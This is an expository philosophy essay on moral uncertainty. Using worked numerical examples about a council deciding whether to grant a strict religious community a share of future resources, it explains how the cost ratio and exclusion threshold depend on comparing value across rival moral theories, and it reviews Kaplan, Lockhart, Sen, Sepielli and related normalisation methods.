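# Comparing value across moral theories and the cost ratio for excluding a value system

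## What the cost ratio is and why it needs a common scale

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or valuable, not about facts. The members of a government might know everything a carbon tax would do to present and future people, yet not know whether to impose it because they are unsure how to weigh the two groups' interests. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use this case in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) to introduce the question of how people should act when they are morally uncertain.

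One decision of this kind concerns the long-term future. Suppose a council must divide resources and influence over the coming centuries among the groups that claim them. Each group has a value system, the set of values it would use its share to promote. Most of the claims raise no difficulty, but one comes from a community that would bring up every generation in strict obedience to a priesthood, with no schooling outside the faith. The council's members disagree about whether this community should have a share, and each member is also torn.

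The council makes a wrongful exclusion if it refuses a share to a value system that should have one, and a wrongful inclusion if it grants a share to one that should not have it. The cost ratio, r, is the cost of a wrongful exclusion divided by the cost of a wrongful inclusion. It determines how confident the council must be that a value system is unacceptable for exclusion to be the better choice.

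### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Let p be the council's credence that the value system is unacceptable, where a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Including the community is a mistake with probability p, and excluding it is a mistake with probability 1 − p. Excluding therefore has the lower expected cost when

p × (cost of wrongful inclusion) > (1 − p) × (cost of wrongful exclusion).

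Dividing through gives p/(1 − p) > r, or equivalently p > r/(1 + r), where r/(1 + r) is the exclusion threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, r is 1 and the council should exclude the value system once it thinks the system is more likely unacceptable than not. If a wrongful exclusion is ten times as bad as the other error, the threshold is 10/11, about 0.909. If it is a tenth as bad, the threshold is 1/11, about 0.091.

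The legal scholar John Kaplan proposed this formula for criminal trials in 1968, with wrongful conviction in place of wrongful exclusion. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, his rule is to convict if the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + Dg/Di). Here Dg stands for how bad it is to let someone guilty go free, and Di for how bad it is to convict someone who did nothing wrong. Since the cost ratio r is Di/Dg, this threshold equals r/(1 + r). Günther (2026) derives the same expression in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* and notes that a ratio of ten recalls William Blackstone's eighteenth-century maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

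However, the maxim is an unreliable guide to r, because on its face it concerns how many errors of each kind a court makes. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, points out that a threshold of 91% need not produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. It can produce any ratio, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well the evidence separates them from the innocent.

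In an invented example, a court tries 1,000 people and assigns each an accurate probability of guilt, 0.95 for 900 of them and 0.05 for the other 100. With a threshold of 0.909, it convicts the 900, of whom 45 are innocent, and acquits the 100, of whom 5 are guilty. That is nine wrongful convictions for every wrongful acquittal, nearly the reverse of Blackstone's ratio. A second court applies the same threshold to 500 people at 0.99 and 500 at 0.80. It convicts 5 innocent people and acquits 400 guilty ones, which is eighty wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. Both courts applied the rule correctly. The same applies to the council. Someone who would rather admit ten bad value systems than exclude one good one has stated a cost ratio only if they are comparing how bad each error is.

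### Why one theory cannot price both errors

In the courtroom case, Günther derives r from a single view of what justice requires. On his retributive view, any false verdict has a baseline cost, and a false conviction multiplies that cost by the severity of the undeserved punishment. He supposes, for illustration, that every three years in prison add one unit of severity, so a thirty-year sentence for murder gives a ratio of ten. Several of Kaplan's critics, including Laurence Tribe, held that a correct conviction and a correct acquittal may differ in value, whereas Günther's retributive view makes them equal. But they are disagreeing about the entries in one table of values, and whichever entries they settle on, the ratio between the two costs has a definite size.

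Facts can then change the ratio. Koppl (2018), in *Comment on Laudan*, describes the philosopher Larry Laudan's proposal to lower the standard of proof for serial felons, on the ground that they are more likely to commit further serious crimes if acquitted. Koppl opposes the proposal, but Kaplan's formula does give a lower threshold when acquittal does more harm.

The council would be equally well placed if it took one moral theory as given. Suppose everyone agrees that the religious community deserves a share provided that its adult members can leave, but nobody knows whether the priests would let them. Suppose also that, on the agreed theory, excluding a community that lets its members leave loses 30 units of value, and including one that doesn't loses 60. Then r is 0.5 and the threshold is one third. Rescaling the losses to 300 and 600 wouldn't change r, because both come from the same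 theory and are multiplied by the same factor.

Suppose instead that the facts are settled (adults may leave, few do) and the disagreement is moral. On theory T1, it matters most that people can live by their own convictions, and the community should get its share. On theory T2, it matters most that children grow up able to choose their convictions, and the community should not get its share. The council also has a middle option, Restrict, which grants a smaller share on condition that children get some outside schooling. The numbers below are invented for illustration and represent choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons a moral theory gives for an option.

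| | Include | Restrict | Exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| T2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |

With Restrict set aside, the choice is between excluding the community and including it. Excluding it is an error only if T1 is true, and that error loses 10 units of T1's value. Including it is an error only if T2 is true, and that error loses 10 units of T2's value. Each theory gives a value for only one of these losses, because including the community is not wrong under T1 and excluding it is not wrong under T2. The numerator of r therefore comes from one theory and the denominator from the other. The two 10s are in different units, like ten pounds and ten dollars, so dividing one by the other does not show that r is 1.

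The difficulty arises for moral theories in general, not only for value systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a person who can save five people by killing one, and who divides her credence evenly between classical utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. What she should do seems to depend on whether four extra deaths are worse according to utilitarianism than killing an innocent person is according to the other theory. It is hard to see what would make either answer correct, particularly since at least one of the theories is false.

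### What the numbers leave open

The tens in the table do not supply the missing information, and the way a moral theory gets its numbers shows why. The usual method, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses gambles. If on T1 a guaranteed Restrict is exactly as choiceworthy as a coin toss between Include and Exclude, then Restrict lies halfway between them, and the values of Include, Restrict and Exclude can be written as 10, 5, 0. If on T2 a guaranteed Restrict is as choiceworthy as a gamble with an 80% chance of Exclude and a 20% chance of Include, then Restrict lies four fifths of the way from Include to Exclude, and the values can be written as 0, 8, 10.

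But one could equally write 0, 800 and 1,000, since the same gambles would still come out equally good. Numbers like these form an interval scale, which fixes only the ratios between differences. Multiplying them all by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them all, leaves the theory unchanged. Temperature scales work the same way. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and the steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86.

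In one respect, the comparison with temperature makes the problem in ethics look easier than it is. Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same thing, so anyone with two thermometers and a pan of water can discover that one Celsius degree equals 1.8 Fahrenheit degrees. We have no similar way to measure how many of T2's units of value equal one of T1's.

DeKay extends the temperature comparison by noting that the Kelvin scale has an absolute zero, and he thinks the prospects of finding one for utility are incredibly slim. An absolute zero would not help the council much anyway, because each cost is a difference between two options on one theory, so the zero cancels out. Calculating r requires a common unit, and a natural zero does not determine the unit.

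The two theories alone are compatible with every positive value of r, so rescaling either one can move the exclusion threshold anywhere between 0 and 1. Multiplying T1's row by 1,000, to 10,000, 5,000 and 0, leaves T1's rankings of options and gambles unchanged but raises r to 1,000 and the threshold from 0.5 to 0.999. Multiplying T2's row by 1,000 instead lowers the threshold to about 0.001. Multiplying T1's original row by t/(1 − t) produces any chosen threshold t strictly between 0 and 1, so a council member who wants a threshold of 0.8 can multiply the row by 4.

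The choice of units matters for serious theories as well as toy examples, even when the theories are about the same thing. Average and total utilitarianism are both about well-being, but the first ranks outcomes by average well-being and the second by the sum. MacAskill and colleagues quote a calculation by Brian Hedden about a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. If one unit of average well-being counts the same as one unit of total well-being, a person who maximises expected value must adopt the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916% sure that average utilitarianism is correct.

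Call the original average a. The total rises by 6 billion × a, from 6 billion × a to 12 billion × a, while the average falls by half of a. The gain is therefore 12 billion times the loss, and the threshold formula gives 12 billion / (12 billion + 1), which is Hedden's percentage. It is so close to 100% because the calculation treats one unit of the total as equal to one unit of the average, which neither theory requires.

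The rescaling argument assumes that a theory's choiceworthiness consists only of its ranking of options and gambles. MacAskill and colleagues deny this, partly because it seems meaningful to say that Laura once thought stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. If they are right, a theory's reasons have a strength that its ranking doesn't capture. The council would still have to find out what that strength is, because the table doesn't show it.

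### The thresholds once a rate is given

An intertheoretic comparison is a claim about how a difference in choiceworthiness on one theory compares in size with a difference on another. The running example needs only one number, the exchange rate k, which is the number of units of T2's value that equal one unit of T1's. Given k, the council can apply the rule that most of the literature starts from, which is to choose the option that maximises expected choiceworthiness. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) defines an option's expected choiceworthiness as the sum, across all theories, of the credence in each theory multiplied by the option's choiceworthiness on it.

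With p as the credence in T2, and everything in T2's units, the sums are:

- Include: 10k(1 − p)
- Restrict: 5k(1 − p) + 8p
- Exclude: 10p

Moving from Include to Restrict loses 5k if T1 is true and gains 8 if T2 is true. The move is worthwhile when 8p exceeds 5k(1 − p), or equivalently when the odds p/(1 − p) exceed 0.625k. Moving from Restrict to Exclude loses another 5k if T1 is true but gains only 2 if T2 is true, because the first move already achieves most of the possible gain on T2. This second move is worthwhile when the odds exceed 2.5k.

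| Exchange rate k | Include gives way to Restrict at p = | Restrict gives way to Exclude at p = |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

If Include and Exclude are the only options, r equals k, and a rate of 1 puts the exclusion threshold at 0.5. Adding Restrict raises the threshold to 0.71, because full exclusion must now be better than a compromise. The formula r/(1 + r) still holds with three options, but it applies to one pair of neighbouring options at a time, and the ratio that matters for exclusion here is 2.5k.

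Choosing a compromise only partly avoids the problem of comparing stakes. A council that cannot compare them may feel safest with Restrict, which is decent on both theories though best on neither, but whether Restrict is the best choice overall depends on the rate, k. Suppose the council is evenly split, with p at 0.5. At a rate of 1, Restrict wins with 6.5 against 5 for each of the others. At a rate of 0.1, Exclude wins with 5, against 4.25 for Restrict and 0.5 for Include. At a rate of 10, Include wins with 50, against 29 for Restrict. For any credence short of certainty, each of the three options is best at some value of k. Even a rough range for k would help, a possibility that welfare economists study as partial comparability.

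The best option does not depend on k while the council consults one theory at a time. On T1, Include is best whether its row is 10, 5, 0 or 10,000, 5,000, 0. But expected choiceworthiness adds across the rows, and a sum of T1 units and T2 units has no meaning until someone converts them to a common scale.

MacAskill and colleagues defend a rule that needs this much information by arguing that moral uncertainty should be treated like any other kind. Moral truths, if there are any, are necessary truths, but we can still assign probabilities to them. The thousandth digit of π is also a necessary matter, and someone who has not worked it out should pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7. They also imagine Sophie, who is sure she should not eat any animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens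 can experience or about what makes something a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

That is a good argument for weighing stakes as well as credences, but it does not give a value for k. Its proponents defend the rule in this form only for theories whose units can be compared. For other theories, they use a method that equalises the theories' variance. Others think the lack of a comparison defeats the whole approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Edward Gracely and Brian Hedden among those who hold that the problem is unsolvable.

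Economists met this problem much earlier, when comparing people rather than theories. In an example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, Alice's choices may reveal how much she prefers coffee to tea, and Bob's how much he prefers beer to vodka, but the unit for measuring each preference is arbitrary, so we cannot tell from their utility functions alone who cares more.

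## Borrowing from welfare economics: equal best and worst outcomes, 1930s to 2013

The economist Lionel Robbins gave the best-known statement of this doubt in *An Essay on the Nature & Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He argued that introspection does not let one person measure what goes on in another's mind, and so "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people". List (2002) quotes the passage in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* as a statement of the orthodox view in economics.

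According to Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Robbins thought comparisons of well-being between people were purely normative and had no scientific content, but he accepted that normative analysis had an important role in economics. An economist who cannot observe how Alice's satisfaction compares with Bob's can therefore make an ethical judgment instead, such as that an hour of severe pain counts the same whoever suffers it. The council cannot do this, because its disagreement is about ethics. Supporters of T1 or T2 would probably reject any ethical premise that settled how the two theories' losses compare.

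The council needs less than a full comparison. List separates comparisons of levels (Alice is better off than Bob) from comparisons of units (coffee instead of tea benefits Alice twice as much as beer instead of vodka benefits Bob). The cost ratio requires only the second kind, because it compares the loss from an error on T1 with the loss from an error on T2. The council doesn't have to work out whether T1's best option is better than T2's best option.

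John Harsanyi showed, without comparing utilities between people, that society's preferences can be represented as a weighted sum of individual utilities if three conditions hold: each person's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, society's preferences do too, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. These conditions don't determine the weights. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, held that whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgements depends on how much factual information we have about the individuals.

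Expected choiceworthiness is also a weighted sum. In the running example, T1's values have the weight k(1 − p) and T2's have the weight p. A council that acts as though a unit of T1 mattered four times as much as a unit of T2 might have a credence of 0.8 in T1 and an exchange rate of 1, or a credence of 0.5 and an exchange rate of 4. It would make the same choices in this decision either way. So even if a council's decisions fit the weighted sum perfectly, that would not be enough to determine its cost ratio.

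### The zero-one rule

The simplest way to fix the weights is to give each person's worst option the value 0 and their best option the value 1. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence* (Sevilla 2009) applies this rule to a man called John. The gambles John would accept determine where his other options fall between 0 and 1, just as gambles determined where Restrict fell on T1 and T2. If we do the same for everyone, a move from worst to best counts equally for each person, and we can compare smaller moves as fractions of it.

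Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that this zero-one rule is the only candidate for anyone who identifies well-being with the satisfaction of preferences. In Sevilla's explanation, if only people's choices matter, and John and another person both have their best option, their choices give no basis for calling either of them better off. Any further information is irrelevant under this theory.

Hausman was arguing against the preference-satisfaction view of well-being, not recommending the zero-one rule. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub sets out Hausman's argument in three steps: the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences, the rule is unfair, and a conception of well-being that does not permit ethically acceptable comparisons is untenable. Weintraub rejects the first step and argues that the third, if correct, would also undermine other plausible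 conceptions of the good.

In one of Sevilla's examples, we can read minds and see that John is depressed even with his best option, while someone else is happy with hers. The zero-one rule still treats them as equally well off. Similarly, when the rule is applied to moral theories, it ignores whether all the options on a council's agenda are nearly equally good on T1, or whether all of them are terrible.

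Amartya Sen had already objected to the rule in his book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). In a passage that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues quote, he grants that giving the worst option 0 and the best option 1 may look fair, but points out that other systems have "comparable symmetry". For example, one could give each person's worst option 0 and make the values of all that person's options add up to 1. This is a serious problem for Hausman's claim of uniqueness, because Sen's alternative also uses only people's choices. Sen offered it only as a counterexample, but Leicht (2023) defends a similar rule for moral theories, in which the choiceworthiness of all the options adds up to the same fixed sum under each theory.

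When the number of options is the same for everyone, Sen's scaling amounts to equalising the distance between the average option and the worst. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, asks why one should not equalise the distance between the best and the average instead. The three scalings give these results in the running example:

| Distance treated as equal on T1 and T2 | Exchange rate k | Restrict gives way to Exclude at p = |
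|---|---|---|
| Best to worst (zero-one) | 1 | 0.71 |
| Average to worst | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Best to average | 0.8 | 0.67 |

The thresholds are close because neither theory's values are very lopsided. But suppose that one theory values four options at 10, 10, 10 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0, 0 and 10. The distance from best to average is 2.5 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second, so equalising it makes a unit of the first theory worth three units of the second. Equalising the distance from average to worst gives the opposite result. The theories are mirror images, so it is hard to see why either should have more weight, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both alternatives for this reason. Sen's objection shows that "use only the rankings and be fair" is too imprecise to determine a single scaling, but it does not show that all scalings are equally good, since the zero-one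 rule treats the two theories alike.

### Knowing the ratio only roughly

Sen's more constructive proposal was to do without an exact rate. He noted that economists had until then treated welfare either as fully comparable, as Alfred Marshall had, or as not comparable at all, as Robbins had. *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen 1970) develops a continuum of assumptions between the two. Pivato reports that Sen motivated it by asking whether Nero's gain when Rome burned outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. One can answer no without knowing exactly how to compare Nero's pleasure with anyone's suffering.

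The method ranks one option above another only if it comes out better under every set of weights within some range. This leaves some pairs of options unranked, but fewer than if we required everyone to agree. Pivato argues that crude comparisons are enough for many policy questions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

Suppose the council is confident only that the cost ratio r lies between 0.5 and 20. (These bounds, like the running example, are invented.) With two options, the exclusion threshold r/(1 + r) then lies between 0.33 and 0.95. Including the value system is better at every ratio in the range if the council's credence that it is unacceptable is below 0.33, and excluding it is better if that credence is above 0.95. Between those figures, the better option depends on the ratio, so the method does not settle the choice.

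That is a wide gap, but the method tells the council more once Restrict is available. Let the exchange rate k range from 0.5 to 20:

| Credence p in T2 | What holds at every rate in the range |
|---|---|
| Below 0.24 | Include is best |
| 0.24 to 0.56 | Exclude is worse than Restrict |
| 0.56 to 0.93 | No option is better than another |
| 0.93 to 0.98 | Include is worse than Restrict |
| Above 0.98 | Exclude is best |

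An evenly split council still cannot choose between Include and Restrict, but it can rule out full exclusion. Restrict, the compromise, is not certain to be best at any credence. For that, the odds p/(1 − p) would have to be above 0.625 times the highest possible rate and below 2.5 times the lowest, which is possible only if the highest rate is less than four times the lowest.

Partial comparability makes good use of rough knowledge of the ratio, but someone has to supply that knowledge. In Nero's case it comes from a judgement that almost everyone shares. Pivato adds that people routinely compare different states of mind in their own lives, as when someone says she enjoys playing the piano more than she did as a teenager. A council member who once accepted T1 and now accepts T2 might compare the theories in a similar way. But she may be remembering how strongly she felt about T1, which could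 differ from how strong her reasons would be if T1 were true.

### From persons to theories

Some philosophers writing about uncertainty between moral theories reached a conclusion much like Robbins's. James Hudson argued in 1989 that a person who is unsure which of two theories is true cannot hedge between them, because each measures the worth of actions in its own unit and she has no way to convert one into the other. Edward Gracely argued in 1996 that it is meaningless to weigh the importance of an act on one theory against its importance on another. He concluded that we should follow the theory most likely to be right, a rule now called My Favourite Theory. For a council choosing between T1 and T2, this rule puts the exclusion threshold at 0.5.

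Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite both. They also cite John Broome, who thinks comparisons between theories are almost never possible and concludes that expected value theory can rarely help with uncertainty about value.

The rescaling argument supports the sceptics' premise, because T1's and T2's rankings are compatible with every exchange rate. But List's discussion of comparisons between people gives a reason to doubt that the sceptics' conclusion follows, since there may be a reasonable way to settle on a comparison even if the evidence does not determine one. He compares the problem with translation, where, on W. V. Quine's view, incompatible schemes for translating a language could fit everything its speakers do. People translate anyway, because long-standing linguistic conventions settle which scheme they use. List thinks that we could fix comparisons between people in a similar way,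 either by giving certain states of affairs a normative significance or by assuming a fixed connection between utility and something observable.

Neither of List's methods is easy to apply to moral theories, because the theories have no observable counterpart to a person's behaviour and they disagree about which states of affairs matter. The council would need a convention that does not favour either side.

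Ted Lockhart proposed a way to compare value across moral theories in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). Sepielli's *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2006) describes the book as the first sustained discussion of how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. Lockhart thought that we should maximise expected moral rightness, and his Principle of Equity among Moral Theories supplies the common scale. In any situation, we should treat each theory's best available action as equally right, and each theory's worst as equally right. This is the zero-one rule with theories in place of people, and later writers call it range normalisation. Lockhart made an exception for theories on which all the available actions are equally right, and counted all those actions as maximally right.

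The rule is attractive because it only requires the council to know how each theory ranks the available options and how far apart it places them. It also stops anyone from gaining influence by inflating a theory's numbers. If a member multiplies T1's row by 1,000, the rule shrinks it back to a range of 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer a different rule, but they show that range normalisation follows from reasonable assumptions under one precise interpretation of the idea that equally credible theories should have equal influence.

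### Lockhart's rule with two options

If the council can only include or exclude the community, each theory has one best option and one worst, and the rule sets the difference in value between them to 1 under both theories. The cost ratio is therefore 1 and the exclusion threshold is 0.5. As long as the two theories disagree, the threshold is the same whether the decision would deny a people any part in the future or just one seat on a minor committee.

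When there are only two options, the rule leads to the same choice as Gracely's. With more than two theories, the council adds up its credence in the theories that favour inclusion, does the same for those that favour exclusion, and goes with the larger total. Lockhart wanted to take account of how much is at stake as well as how likely each theory is, but with two options the stakes don't affect the result.

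Sepielli objects in his review that the principle requires us to treat theories equally even when they have different amounts of rightness at stake. For example, whether to tell a lie may matter little on utilitarianism but a great deal on Kant's theory.

We can test Lockhart's rule without knowing how stakes compare across theories, because we can compare the stakes of two decisions on a single theory. This gives us a reply to a defender who says that the rule cannot get the comparison across theories wrong if there is no fact about it. Suppose the council must decide whether to deny the community its entire share, and later whether to deny a similar community a thousandth of a share. On T1, the loss from excluding is 10 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. On T2, the loss from including is 10 in both, because even a small share would let the priests bring up children without outside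 schooling. If the exchange rate between the theories is the same for both decisions, then whatever it is, the cost ratio in the second case must be a thousandth of the ratio in the first. Lockhart's rule makes the ratio 1 in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one of them.

The exception for indifferent theories also produces an odd jump. If Include is worth 10 on T1 and Exclude is worth 9.99, the rule scales the difference up to a full unit, and a council with a credence of 0.6 in T1 must include the community. If Exclude is worth exactly 10, T1 has no effect, and the council must exclude the community. An arbitrarily small change in what T1 implies can thus reverse the decision, even though the two options are almost equally good on T1.

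### Changing the ratio by adding an option

With Include, Restrict and Exclude all available, the best and worst options are 10 units apart on each theory, so k is 1 and Exclude becomes the best choice at p = 0.71. Suppose somebody adds a fourth option, excluding the community and also punishing its adherents, that is worth −90 on T1 and 10 on T2. Neither theory ranks it above Exclude, so the council has no reason to choose it.

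Merely having persecution on the list of options changes the decision. T1's values now run from −90 to 10, a range of 100, while T2's still cover a range of 10. Lockhart's rule makes the two ranges equal, so one unit of T1 is now worth a tenth of a unit of T2, and k falls from 1 to 0.1. Exclude becomes the best choice at p = 0.20. An evenly split council would previously have chosen Restrict, but now it must exclude the community altogether. Because persecution is terrible according to T1, including it as an option makes T1's objection to ordinary exclusion count for less.

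The other side could use the same method. Suppose a member proposes to include the community and also put it in charge of schooling its neighbours' children, an option worth 5 on T1 and −90 on T2. If this is the only option added to the original three, T2's range grows to 100, k rises to 10, and Exclude becomes best only at p = 0.96. Whoever draws up the agenda can move the exclusion threshold far in either direction by adding proposals that nobody wants to adopt.

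Sen's and Sepielli's alternative scalings do not help here. With the punishment option on the list, equalising the distance from average to worst gives a rate of 0.098, and equalising the distance from best to average gives 0.104. All three methods set T1's unit by the options on the list, so a single very bad option can shrink it.

Sepielli's 2013 paper objects to Lockhart's principle on several grounds, which the example illustrates. The ranking of Restrict and Exclude depends on which other actions are available. The principle also compares the theories inconsistently, since one unit of T1 is worth one unit of T2 in the first decision and a tenth of a unit in the second. If the principle is supposed to describe how the two theories really compare, this comes close to refuting it, because adding an option changes neither theory.

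He also objects that the principle can lead people to make a series of choices that is worse than another they could have made. Suppose the council has a credence of 0.3 in T2 and must decide about two communities that are alike in every relevant way. In the first case, the agenda has the original three options, so k is 1 and the rule requires the council to include the community. In the second, the agenda also has the punishment option, so k is 0.1 and the rule requires the council to exclude the community. Together, the two decisions are worth 10 on T1 and 10 on T2. Choosing Restrict both times would have been worth 10 on T1 and 16 on T2, which is better on one theory and no worse on the other. If Restrict were worth slightly more than 5 on T1, choosing it twice would have been better on both theories.

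This conclusion requires no comparison between T1 and T2, so sceptics like Hudson and Gracely should accept it too. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that My Favourite Theory and several other approaches that avoid intertheoretic comparisons can, like Lockhart's rule, prescribe a sequence of choices that is worse according to every theory the person has any credence in.

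Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that any method which rescales the theories separately for each decision can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. The paradox of majority voting shows this for Lockhart's rule. Suppose the council divides its credence equally among three theories. One ranks the options Include, Restrict, Exclude. Another ranks them Restrict, Exclude, Include. The last ranks them Exclude, Include, Restrict, perhaps because it counts meddling in how the community lives as the worst thing the council could do. Since each choice between two options goes to the side with more credence, Include beats Restrict, Restrict beats Exclude, and Exclude beats Include, each by two thirds to one third. The rule was meant to use how strong the reasons are on each theory, but it discards that information in these pairwise choices. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that rankings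 without any interpersonal comparison cannot in general produce a collective ranking that satisfies some minimal conditions.

The best remaining defence of the rule is to treat it as a fair procedure rather than a claim about how theories really compare. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues allow that a normalisation might be a way to reach an equitable agreement among views with no true common scale, much as voters might all score the candidates from 0 to 1. People tolerate some strategic manipulation of voting systems. On this reading, however, a cost ratio of 1 is part of the procedure, so the council could not cite it as evidence that the two errors are equally bad. The council would also still have to explain why the procedure should let an unwanted proposal cut its exclusion threshold from 0.71 to 0.20.

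### Equal ranges over all possible decisions

An obvious repair is to stop rescaling for each decision. Lockhart's rule is a narrow normalisation, meaning it rescales theories over the options in one decision. A broad normalisation rescales them once, over all the options a person might ever face. If the punishment option was already among those possibilities, adding it to a particular decision does not change the scaling. The stakes of a decision can also differ between theories, since its options may cover a large part of one theory's range and a small part of another's.

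Sepielli thinks a version of this repair that covers every conceivable situation also has serious flaws. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention that on many moral views an option's choiceworthiness depends on the alternatives, so it may have no single value to include in the range. Some theories also have no best possible option. On total utilitarianism, for example, one can always imagine a world with more happy people, so there is nothing to set equal to 1.

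The broad rule is also much harder to use. The council would have to know where excluding this community falls between the best and worst things anyone could possibly do, according to each theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think this is acceptable in an account of what makes a decision correct, as opposed to a procedure for making decisions. It is a considerable drawback for a council that wants to know its exclusion threshold.

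A deeper problem arises even for theories that have a best and a worst option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate it with Sophie, who has a credence of 1% in an absolutist theory and 99% in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Utilitarianism requires her to lie, but the absolutist theory forbids it.

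Under the absolutist theory in this example, actions are either permitted or forbidden, so a lie takes Sophie from the top of the scale to the bottom. If the two theories have equal ranges, lying is as wrong under absolutism as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is under utilitarianism. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and according to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, she must do so even if her credence in absolutism is 0.000001%.

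A rough calculation shows why the credence can be so small. If a happy life counts as 1 and a life of agony as −1, utilitarianism has a range of 20 billion. If Sophie's family has four members and saving them is worth 4, lying gains one five-billionth of the range under utilitarianism but loses the whole range under absolutism. She should therefore refuse to lie if her credence in absolutism is greater than about one in five billion. A credence of 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million, is well above that threshold.

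Under Lockhart's narrow rule, Sophie would do the opposite and tell the lie. With only two options, each theory has a full unit at stake, so she would follow the theory she thinks 99% likely. The narrow rule avoids Sophie's problem by ignoring the stakes, so it fails in other cases. The broad rule does account for the stakes, but its method gives enormous influence to any theory that puts nearly everything into two categories.

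This matters for exclusion because many people think of value systems as either abhorrent or acceptable. Suppose that on one theory those are the only two categories, and granting a share to an abhorrent value system is as bad as anything could be. Suppose that a rival theory has many degrees of better and worse, and that on this theory excluding this community would lose a thousandth of the distance between the best and worst possible options. Under the broad rule, the cost ratio is 1/1,000, and the council should exclude the community once its credence in the harsher theory reaches about 0.001. If the two-category theory instead absolutely forbids excluding anyone, and the graded theory favours exclusion, the ratio is 1,000 and the threshold is about 0.999.

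In both cases, the two-category theory prevails because it makes no finer distinctions, but that is no reason to think more is at stake if it is true. Range normalisation depends only on the values a theory gives its best and worst options, so it doesn't reflect how the other options are distributed between them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore propose equalising the theories' variance, a measure of spread that depends on every option.

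## Fixing the scale by what rival theories agree on, 2006 to 2023

Lockhart's rule and its variants depend only on the pattern of numbers in each theory's row, not on what the options are, so if T1 and T2 agree about how bad something is, that agreement has no effect on the exchange rate. Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, suggested starting from such agreement by finding a pair of options whose values differ by the same amount on both theories. That difference then serves as a unit for measuring everything else. Sepielli (2009), in *What to do when you don't know what to do*, proposed a version of the same idea. MacAskill and colleagues call this a common ground account.

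Suppose that torturing one person is equally bad on T1 and T2. To use this assumption, the council must know how each theory weighs torture against the community's share. Suppose one person's torture is as bad as losing 2 units on T1 and 0.5 units on T2 (these figures, like the rest of the example, are invented). A wrongful exclusion, which loses 10 units on T1, is then as bad as torturing five people, and a wrongful inclusion, which loses 10 units on T2, is as bad as torturing twenty. The cost ratio r is 5/20, or 0.25, so the exclusion threshold with two options is 0.2. With Restrict available, Exclude becomes the best choice at p = 0.38.

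This works only if both theories condemn torture and each allows trade-offs between torture and the losses at stake. If no amount of pain could be as bad on T2 as one child's losing the chance to choose a way of life, then no number of tortures would equal T2's loss. Above all, torture must be exactly as bad on T1 as on T2. The figures 2 and 0.5 come from the theories, but r also depends on the claim that these figures stand for the same amount of badness, which neither theory implies.

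Apparent points of agreement can also conflict. Suppose an early death is as bad as losing 4 units on either theory. If the council treats early death as the shared unit instead of torture, k is 1 rather than 0.25. But an early death is as bad as two tortures on T1 and eight on T2, so the theories can't agree about both, and the council has to decide which agreement is real.

Sepielli's test seemed to avoid this judgement. If two theories agree on the ratio between two differences in value, we may infer that each difference is the same size on both theories. MacAskill and colleagues show that the test contradicts itself, using utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Suppose a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length in years. Annie and Betty are both 16 and will each live nine more years if we save them. On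 either theory, saving the second person adds as much value as saving the first. Each rescue is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so by the test one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If Annie and Betty are 64, the two rescues are still equally valuable on each theory, but each is now worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian. One prioritarian unit then equals about 16.5 utilitarian units. Sepielli later abandoned the test because of this objection.

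### Total and average utilitarianism

Two theories can measure the same good in the same way and still have no stable unit in common. Total and average utilitarians might agree completely about how well off each person is, but in a population of N, raising one person's well-being by one unit raises the total by 1 and the average by 1/N. If we treat that improvement as equally good on both theories, one unit of average well-being is worth N units of total well-being, so the exchange rate depends on the size of the population.

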